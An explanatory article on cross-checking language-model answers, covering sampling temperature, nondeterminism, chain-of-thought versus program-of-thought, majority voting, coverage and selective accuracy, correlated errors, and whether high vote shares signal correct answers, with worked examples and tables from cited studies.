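# Cross-checking a language model's answer before trusting it: agreement between methods, external checkers, majority voting and stopping rules

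## What a second check on an answer is for, and how it is measured

A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the wording does little to help a reader tell them apart. Systems that rely on these answers, such as tutoring services and software agents that carry out long tasks unattended, therefore often run a second check before using one. The check may be another answer from the same model, an answer from a different prompt or model, or an outside program that tests the result. Every check takes extra time or computation. A check doesn't help when it goes wrong in the same way as the first answer, and most research on checking is about how often that happens.

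### Why the same question gets different answers

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software running the model then picks one token. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe several ways of picking. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely candidates. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is:

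$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, $\beta$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the remaining tokens. Suppose only two remain, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token is chosen almost every time, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

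A single draw can change much of the answer, because the model computes each token from the ones before it. If one run starts a solution with the price and another starts with the discount, the two may diverge early and end at different numbers. A sample is one complete answer drawn this way.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still give varying outputs at temperature zero, a setting that should remove the variation. The lab's explanation, as described in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and a change in the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the sum because computers round as they go. A machine that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, because each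 4 is lost in rounding. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. The real discrepancies are far smaller, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they affect the output when two leading tokens have nearly equal scores and a difference in the last bits swaps their order.

This leftover variation is a poor basis for a check. Repeating a question at temperature zero mostly reruns the same computation, so the answers will almost always agree, whether they are right or wrong.

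### One problem solved two ways

Answers also vary with the prompt. Two prompting methods come up constantly in work on checking. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step in ordinary language before it answers. Program-of-thought prompting has it write a program, and the answer is whatever the program outputs when it runs. Take this problem:

> A bakery makes 5 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 2 rolls to each of 18 customers, then gives a quarter of the remaining rolls to a shelter. How many rolls does it keep?

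A chain-of-thought answer might run: five trays of 12 make 60 rolls; 18 customers take 36 of them, which leaves 24; a quarter of 24 is 6; the bakery keeps 18. A program-of-thought answer might be:

```python
rolls = 5 * 12
left = rolls - 2 * 18
shelter = left // 4
print(left - shelter)
```

A Python interpreter runs the four lines and prints 18. In the first version, the model does the arithmetic itself and could make a slip such as 24 − 6 = 16. The interpreter does not make that slip, though a program can fail in ways that prose cannot, such as by crashing. The two methods are useful together because they can fail differently. But if the model takes "a quarter of the remaining rolls" to mean a quarter of all 60, then 15 rolls go to the shelter in both versions, and both arrive at 9. Comparing the two versions cannot expose this shared wrong answer.

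Outside arithmetic, a program also needs a source of facts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Unbiased Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write Python programs to answer yes/no questions. When a program needed a fact, a helper function sent a short query to the same model that had written the program. The logic ran as code, but factual errors could still get in, as they could in a chain of thought.

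Their design did address a different kind of repeated error. GPT-4 first rewrote each question in general terms, so that "Is Miami on the American West Coast?" became a question about whether City X is on Coast Y. The model under test saw only this general version when it wrote its program. In one example, GPT-3.5 kept giving a wrong answer to a question that combined a sport with prime numbers, apparently because it associated prime numbers so strongly with mathematics. When it worked from the general version, which left out those words, its program gave the right answer. Drawing more samples from the original prompt would probably have repeated the mistake.

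### Choosing an answer and accepting one

Checks have two main uses. When a system must answer every question, it uses the check to choose the best of several candidate answers, and performance is measured by accuracy over all questions. When the system may decline to answer, it accepts an answer only if the answer passes the check. Otherwise it abstains, either giving no answer or passing the question to a person or a stronger system.

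Zhou and colleagues used agreement both to choose answers and to filter out unreliable ones. They ran several candidate programs for each question and took the most frequent result, a procedure called majority voting. To collect practice questions with trustworthy answers, they also had the model answer each generated question ten times and discarded every question on which fewer than eight answers matched. Majority voting gives an answer even when the vote is badly split, while the filter is meant to discard such questions.

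Accuracy alone cannot describe a system that abstains, since it could reach 100% by answering one very easy question. Two figures have to go together:

- Coverage is the fraction of questions on which the system accepts an answer.
- Selective accuracy is the fraction of accepted answers that are correct.

A wrong answer that passes the check is a false acceptance. With coverage $c$ and selective accuracy $s$, false acceptances make up a fraction $c(1-s)$ of all questions. Rejecting a correct answer does less obvious harm, but it uses up human time or calls to a more expensive model.

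Before relying on their filter, Zhou and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions with known answers. They drew ten chain-of-thought samples per question from Llama-70B-instruct and measured accuracy at different levels of agreement. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculated from those, assuming that accuracy in every row is measured on the same majority answer to each question.

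| Rule for accepting | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Right answers turned away, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 81.1% | 18.9 | 0 |
| At least 8 of 10 samples agree | 73% | 89.7% | 7.5 | 15.6 |
| All 10 samples agree | 47% | 97.2% | 1.3 | 35.4 |

Requiring unanimity removed more than nine-tenths of the errors. It also rejected 53 of every 100 questions, and the model had answered about two-thirds of those correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected questions. If a person can review them easily, the result may be excellent. If they go unanswered, the system discards about 35 right answers per 100 questions to avoid fewer than 18 wrong ones.

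In the table, questions with eight or nine matching samples, which the looser rule accepts and the stricter rule rejects, make up 26% of the set. The majority answer was right on about 76% of them, which is below the model's average over the whole set. On questions with fewer than eight matching samples, it was right about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Most of the benefit of high agreement therefore came from the unanimous group.

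These figures come from a 2024 model that is far behind current ones. The yes/no format also makes agreement unusually easy. If you toss a fair coin ten times, at least eight tosses will land on the same side about 11% of the time. The thresholds therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model or task, but every check that lets a system abstain trades coverage for accuracy.

### When the attempt and the check fail together

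Error correlation is the tendency of two attempts to be wrong on the same questions. A small calculation brings out why it matters so much. Suppose two attempts at yes/no questions are each wrong with probability $e$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

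Suppose each of two attempts is wrong 10% of the time, and the system accepts an answer only when the two match. If the errors are independent, both attempts fail on 1% of questions, coverage is 82% and selective accuracy is 98.8%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both attempts fail on 5.5% of questions, coverage rises to 91% and selective accuracy falls to about 94%. At a correlation of 1, the system accepts every answer and is right 90% of the time, the same as with one attempt.

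Coverage rises as a check misses more errors, so without an answer key, an operator can't easily tell whether high coverage means that the model seldom errs or that the check seldom objects.

The calculation is for yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match. When a question has many possible answers, two wrong answers may differ, and comparing them then reveals the error. A wrong answer is accepted only if both attempts produce it. The bakery problem shows that this need not be rare, because a natural misreading leads to one particular wrong number.

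Using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and a range of language models on short everyday problems, then altered a word or so to change the correct answer. Both groups could say that a bowl of soup gets warmer in one situation, but made mistakes when the soup was on the table and the right word was "colder". Even the odd-looking failures on individual items recurred from one model to the next, and two models that fail on the same item will not correct each other on it.

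### Easy questions in 2026

Models have improved enormously since the StrategyQA test, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they still need checks on simple questions. The benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models by the share of single answers that were right and by the share of families on which a model was right every time. A model gets four attempts at each variant, so it needs 16 correct answers to pass a family on the stricter measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

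The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All five leaders scored 100% on a lenient measure that allowed repeated tries. They could produce the right answer but did not do so reliably, so both kinds of check can still help.

The drop from 97% to 86% is too small for the errors to have been scattered at random. If a model were right on 97% of answers and its errors fell independently and evenly, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that. Faisal reports that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right, which would imply passing 70% of families under the same assumption, but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must have clustered in a small number of families. Most questions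 are therefore safe without asking again, but on the few that are not, a second attempt is much more likely than average to fail too.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. People also made mistakes, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less there than on text. If a model has misjudged a picture, thinking for longer may not help much.

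Small error rates matter more when a task requires a series of answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with these single-try scores can still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step is 97% accurate, errors are independent and nothing is checked, the chance of having made no mistakes drops below one half at the 23rd step.

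### What each check compares, and what it costs

Some checks compare an answer with other answers, while an external checker tests the answer itself. External checkers are either sound or learned. A sound checker, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof, never accepts an answer that violates the conditions it was given to check. A learned checker is a model trained or prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, and it can be wrong. A stopping rule is a condition for ending further attempts, for example when the answer has stopped changing. Any of these can also be used in a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and the system calls a more expensive one only if that answer fails the check.

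| Check | What it compares | Cost of one more check |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Final answers from several samples of one model | One more full answer from that model |
| Agreement between prompting methods | A chain-of-thought answer and a program-of-thought answer | One more full answer, plus running the program |
| Agreement between models | Answers from different models to the same question | One more full answer, at the other model's price |
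| Sound checker | The answer and a set of exact conditions | Computing time, plus the work of writing the conditions in testable form |
| Learned checker | The answer and a model's judgement of it | One model call to read and grade the answer |
| Stopping rule | The latest answer and the earlier ones | Almost nothing for the comparison; each further attempt costs a full answer |

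## Majority voting over repeated answers from one model

Majority voting needs only one model and one prompt, so it is the easiest of these checks to set up. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and named it self-consistency, the term most later papers use.

### The procedure

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step, and draw several samples at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and drew 40 samples per question.
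2. Extract the final answer from each sample and set the reasoning aside. Their prompts led the model to finish with "The answer is", so a short program could read off the number that followed.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "$18", "18" and "18.00" should count as one answer.
4. Return the answer with the largest group.

If $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

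$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when the answer in sample $i$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the most votes. "Majority" is used loosely here, since the winner may have fewer than half the votes. Every vote counts the same. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that sample, adjusted for length, and accuracy hardly changed.

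In one example, the problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached 25 by different methods. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. A majority vote over all three answers therefore returns 25.

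Majority voting needs a rule for breaking ties. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined votes of 50 samples each from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Ties occurred in 7.5% of votes on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and in 0.8% of votes on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They broke each tie by choosing the tied answer that came first in a fixed order, and choosing at random instead made almost no difference to their analysis.

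Some samples also end without a readable answer, often because they reached the length limit. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) dropped these samples before voting. On one question, 33 of 65 samples had no readable answer, and counting them as votes for a blank answer changed whether voting appeared to do harm.

### Five samples and two possible answers

Take a yes/no question on which each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are:

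$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

With $p = 0.7$, exactly three samples are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, which adds up to about 84%. With $p = 0.4$ the three terms are 23.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%, and the vote is right only about 32% of the time. Larger votes push the two cases further apart:

| One sample is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 25 |
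|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 55% of the time | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 21% | 15% |

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses the same model of voting. As the number of samples grows, the chance of a correct vote tends to 1 if $p$ is above one half and to 0 if it is below. The change is slow when $p$ is near one half. In the middle row, 25 samples take 25 times as much compute as one and raise accuracy by 14 points.

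### When 40% is enough

When there are more than two possible answers, voting can pick the right one most of the time even if the model is right in only 40% of samples. Suppose the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, so that each comes up 10% of the time. In a vote of five, the right answer always wins if it appears at least three times, which happens 31.7% of the time. It can also win with two votes, which it gets 34.6% of the time. In 56% of those cases the three wrong samples all differ and the right answer wins outright, and in another 42% two of them match and force a tie. If the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right about 60% of the time. That is nearly double the 32% it would reach if the right answer needed three votes to win, with the same accuracy per sample.

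The winning share can be even lower. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a case where the right answer appears only 20% of the time but wins because the wrong answers all differ.

Taking more samples makes a correct majority vote more certain when the right answer is more likely than the most likely wrong one. Otherwise, it makes a wrong vote more certain. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. According to them, the vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples. The chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising after that, but voting cannot select a right answer that is in the minority.

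Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting on 150 competition problems with three open reasoning models and 16 samples per problem. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the samples could have corrected the other 57%.

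A model's wrong answers often agree because many questions have one wrong answer that it gives repeatedly. To test how much of the agreement this explains, Zhang and colleagues used the model's other runs to estimate how often it gave each wrong answer to each question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. If the simulated wrong majorities show as much agreement as the real ones, a stable most common wrong answer for each question is enough to explain them. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, where the rest is consistent with the most common wrong answer changing from run to run.

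For a given question, repeated samples are close to independent; Bay and Yearick measured the remaining dependence as near zero. The samples' errors are still correlated across questions because all samples for a question come from the same probabilities, which on some questions favour a wrong answer. Drawing more samples does not change those probabilities.

### Gains that shrink as models improve

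In the original experiments, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains on commonsense questions, such as from 79.0% to 80.7% on one multiple-choice set. The weakest model they tried, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, as expected when a model's most common answer is nearly always wrong. They noted that 5 or 10 samples usually give most of the benefit.

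Much of the gain from voting came from random sampling. For another model, LaMDA-137B, voting over 40 greedy answers, each from a prompt with its examples in a different order, scored 19.2% on GSM8K. Voting over 40 randomly sampled answers scored 27.7%, and a single greedy answer scored 17.1%.

Majority voting improves accuracy less with later models. Oh and Lee (2026) compared single answers with majority votes over ten answers in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The last column below is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

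| Model and test | Source | Samples | One answer | Vote | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | Wang and colleagues | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Oh and Lee | 10 | 83.2% | 92.2% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | Oh and Lee | 10 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Oh and Lee | 10 | 65.1% | 68.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | Loo | 15 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 80% |

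On GSM8K, the gain from majority voting falls from 18 points to 9 to 1 as the models improve. The share of errors removed does not fall in the same way and is highest for the strongest model. That highest figure is weak evidence, because a gain of 1.6 points on a 500-problem test is at most eight problems. Loo also used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

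Loo argues against voting mostly because extra samples use many more tokens for little gain in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.2% with three samples, and the next twelve added 0.4 points, or at most two problems. On HotpotQA, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4% from 20 samples, which used about 20 times the tokens. Its accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo attributes to stray wrong samples on questions the model had already solved. This explanation is doubtful because a larger vote should be more reliable on a question the model usually gets right. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so chance or the second model could explain a small drop.

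*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) has results relevant to both of Loo's points. In votes of eight, the chance that voting would give a wrong answer to a problem the model mostly got right was never above 0.2%. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 percentage points for models that write out long reasoning before they answer and 3.5 for models that do not. But the reasoning models started at about 95%, and voting removed the same fraction of errors, one quarter, in both groups.

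Althoubi made a closer comparison using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model itself. Across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This makes it harder for a right answer in the minority to win. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell, from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

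Majority voting now brings little benefit for the extra sampling on tests that models nearly always pass, because most of the samples only confirm right answers. It can still be worthwhile on harder material. In Oh and Lee's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gained 13 points on MATH from voting over ten samples.

### Questions on which voting does harm

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most individual questions. Bahuguna measured this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with two small models that do not use long reasoning. For each question, Bahuguna drew 64 samples and compared the accuracy of one sample with the expected accuracy of a vote over 64.

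| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The result was not a lucky find in the data. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions, publicly fixed a prediction that voting would hurt at least a third of the rest, and then found rates of 60.3% and 65.6% on the other 151. (Three questions from the first set had leaked into the second, too few to matter here.)

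Voting can raise a model's average score while making it less accurate on most questions, as a made-up test of ten questions shows. On six questions, the model is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often. On three, it is right half the time and its wrong answers vary. On the last, it is always right. With one answer per question, its average score is 37%. With a vote over a very large number of answers, its accuracy falls to zero on the first six questions, rises to 100% on the next three and stays at 100% on the last, for an average of 40%. The average rises because the three gains of 50 points outweigh the six losses of 20 points.

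*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported that extra calls help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so average accuracy can rise and then fall. Bahuguna later found the same mixture of easy and hard questions, but average accuracy did not fall.

Voting does less damage than the share of questions it harms suggests. The vote over 64 samples got about 63% of questions wrong for Qwen and 69% for Llama, only slightly more than the shares it harmed. Most of the harmed questions are therefore ones the model was likely to get wrong anyway, and voting removed the remaining chance of a lucky correct answer. An operator who can't tell which questions voting will harm still does a little better by voting on all of them. The losses would matter more if operators could recognise those questions and skip the vote.

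There would be plenty to gain from that. With the answer key in hand, Bahuguna chose the best number of samples for each question and reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are inflated, because the same samples served both to choose and to score. Bahuguna's corrected estimate is a possible gain of 10 to 12 points over a single sample for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Two rules that work without an answer key captured almost none of it beyond what plain voting already gave:

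- **Agreement among a few samples.** The system drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Accuracy came within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. The rule did save work, using about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.
- **Average uncertainty per token.** The system drew four samples and accepted their most common answer if the model had been confident of its tokens on average. This matched plain voting to within 0.1 points, even though Bahuguna had tuned the threshold on the same questions. A Qwen answer ran to about 600 tokens, only one of which was the chosen option, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

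Bahuguna then took fresh samples from Qwen and measured, at the answer token alone, the odds the model gave its chosen letter over the next most likely one. These odds were just as high in samples that disagreed with the majority, where the median was at least about 780 million to one. Within a single question, the odds did not separate right samples from wrong ones. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Bahuguna did not build a rule on this signal, so a more elaborate use of it might still work.

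It is not settled why agreement fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates a model's errors on the same wrong answers, but Bahuguna's models were not using a reasoning mode, so this cannot fully explain their failure. Althoubi also found that on GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half its samples right on 47% of questions with reasoning off and on 34% with it on. This suggests voting would do harm on fewer questions with a stronger model, but Bahuguna could not test this directly because three reasoning models were unavailable or too expensive to run to completion on a rented service. The existing evidence therefore covers two small models on one benchmark, whose wrong options experts wrote to be plausible. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

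### Long documents

Bahuguna's questions were hard because of their content, but a model can also go wrong repeatedly because of where the relevant passage sits in a long text. Language models tend to use some parts of their input better than others, often the beginning and the end, and the model processes the same text in the same order for every sample.

Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, tested eight models on seven long-document datasets, with eight samples per question. Of the 56 pairings of model and dataset, 53 showed no significant improvement over a single greedy answer, and many got worse. Only one dataset, a multiple-choice reading test, used an ordinary vote, and none of the models improved significantly on it. The other six had free-text answers, so GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses, and its poor choices could explain part of those results.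 The study also compared samples drawn at a temperature of 1 with greedy answers, which may have put the samples at a disadvantage from the start.

A controlled experiment by Byerly and Khashabi gives firmer evidence about the cause. They gave the models 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between the beginning, middle and end. In one version the models had to give the answer, and in the other they had to identify the right document. The researchers counted how many of the eight samples were correct before combining them. When the models had to identify the document and it came last of 30, all eight samples were wrong nearly 60% of the time. In one case, seven of the eight samples took their answer from the first document when the right one was at the end.

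Combining samples cannot recover an answer that none of them contains. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 16 improved results by less than one point when models had to answer the question and worsened them when models had to find the document. Changing the prompt or the temperature changed overall accuracy but did not remove the effect of position. Byerly and Khashabi suggest, but did not test, retrieving short passages first and voting on those. Their models date from 2024, and their documents ran to about 10,000 tokens in the position experiment, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

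### When answers are free text or code

Counting votes requires deciding which answers are the same. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, a few formatting rules are enough, but names are harder. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen King" got 47 votes and "Steven King" got 1, while the correct answer, Dean Koontz, got 42. Exact matching counts the two spellings as different answers. Merging them here would only have added a vote to the wrong answer, but in a close vote, a split like this could make the right answer lose its lead.

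Marina and colleagues replaced the vote count with a small trained ranking program. It scores each answer by its frequency, its length, its similarity in meaning to the other answers, and the consistency of the reasoning behind it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the program did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. The gain was much smaller on mathematics. The program also needs training questions with known answers.

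For whole paragraphs, exact matching is useless, because two samples will almost never be identical. Three substitutes look for the response that has most in common with the rest. One measures overlap in wording. Another, called Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the responses into a single prompt and asks the model which is the most consistent. Oh and Lee built a third, which adds six trained tokens to the end of each response. The model turns these into a list of numbers that represents the response's meaning, and the system picks the response whose numbers are closest to the others'. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B with ten samples were:

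| How the system compares responses | Average score, short answers | Average score, long answers | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of final answers | 72.2 | does not apply | almost none |
| Overlap in wording | 70.0 | 63.8 | 0.03% |
| The model picks the most consistent response | 67.7 | 64.8 | 7.4% |
| Trained tokens | 72.3 | 65.2 | 0.2% |

The extra time is in addition to the time needed to generate the ten responses, which is far longer. A single response averaged 64.3 on the short-answer tests, so asking the model to pick lost more than half of the gain from voting. Oh and Lee also checked how often each method picked a response from the largest group of matching answers. A random pick did so 75% of the time, overlap in wording 80%, the model's own choice 79% and the trained tokens 93%. Overlap in wording and the model's own choice are therefore only loosely forms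 of voting.

A system can run code, unlike prose, so it can group candidate programs that produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even when they share hardly a line. The methods that Oh and Lee compared do not run the programs, and their gains on code were small. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the trained tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 54.5% to 57.9%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.3% both with a single response and with the trained tokens, but 79.9% when it picked from its own ten programs.

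## Whether a high vote share means the answer is right

A majority vote gives a winning answer and a vote share, the fraction of samples that gave that answer. The rule tried on StrategyQA used the vote share as a confidence score, accepting an answer only when at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. Some wrong answers also pass such a rule, so it is useful only if right answers are much more likely to pass.

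### The 80% rule on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested vote share on GPQA Diamond and AIME with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course, whom the study calls runners, collected the data. Each runner compared two models, or two prompts for one model, on an assigned set of questions and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Together they produced 265,000 samples on 394 questions. The sets overlapped, so an average of 2.5 runners sampled each question under the same conditions.

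The table applies the 80% rule to the results on GPQA Diamond. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 58% | 59% | 72% | 73% | 39% |
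| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 83% | 71% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. A rule that accepted only answers with this level of agreement rejected nearly a quarter of the questions but still accepted 71% of the wrong answers, so it raised accuracy by only four percentage points. The rule worked better for GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate overall and whose samples agreed less. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may make a model give the same answer more consistently without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

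Ding also measured the rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was right. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so a high vote share is some evidence for an answer. The correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA Diamond in all six comparisons, perhaps because samples that fail to solve a problem are less likely to match when there are 1,000 possible answers instead of four.

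Selective accuracy also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. With chain-of-thought, the rule accepted 39% of GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. The rates for Llama-70B on StrategyQA were similar, at 40% and 81%. Yet selective accuracy was 72% for GPT-4.1 mini and 90% for Llama-70B, mainly because their accuracy before the rule was applied was 58% and 81%. If a threshold is chosen on easy questions, a larger share of the answers it accepts on hard ones will be wrong, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well.

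An answer can be wrong even when every sample agrees on it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight samples per medical question, with Qwen3-8B as their main model. On MedQA, a standard set of medical questions, all eight samples agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

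Vote share worked much better in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which combined it with six other signals that take little compute, such as answer length, to score the winning answer from four samples on each of 100 questions. The vote was right on 62 of them. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, but only 6 of the next 25 were. The scoring formula was fitted and tested on different parts of the same 100 questions, so the result needs repeating on new ones.

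### Option order and faulty answer keys

In a multiple-choice test, samples can agree on a letter for reasons that have little to do with the option's content. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, sampling 50 answers per order. If a model were choosing by content, the same content should win the vote in all three orders. This happened on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for mini. After shuffling, accuracy fell from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for mini, although these falls are uncertain with only 48 questions. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

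Part of the vote share on GPQA therefore comes from the position of the options. A system could shuffle the options before each sample, so that a preference for a letter would spread votes across different answers instead of adding them to one. Ding did not test shuffling as a fix.

Faulty answer keys distort the figures in the other direction, by making a model look confidently wrong more often than it is. Ding reports that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer on record. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and read every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct, and each model had one more on the same disputed question, which the researchers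 dropped. A model will often repeat a correct answer, so correct answers that the key marks wrong collect among the "errors" with a high vote share.

The true figure for GPT-4.1 may therefore be somewhat below 48%. But faulty keys are a poor explanation for its difference from mini, since both models were tested on the same questions with the same keys.

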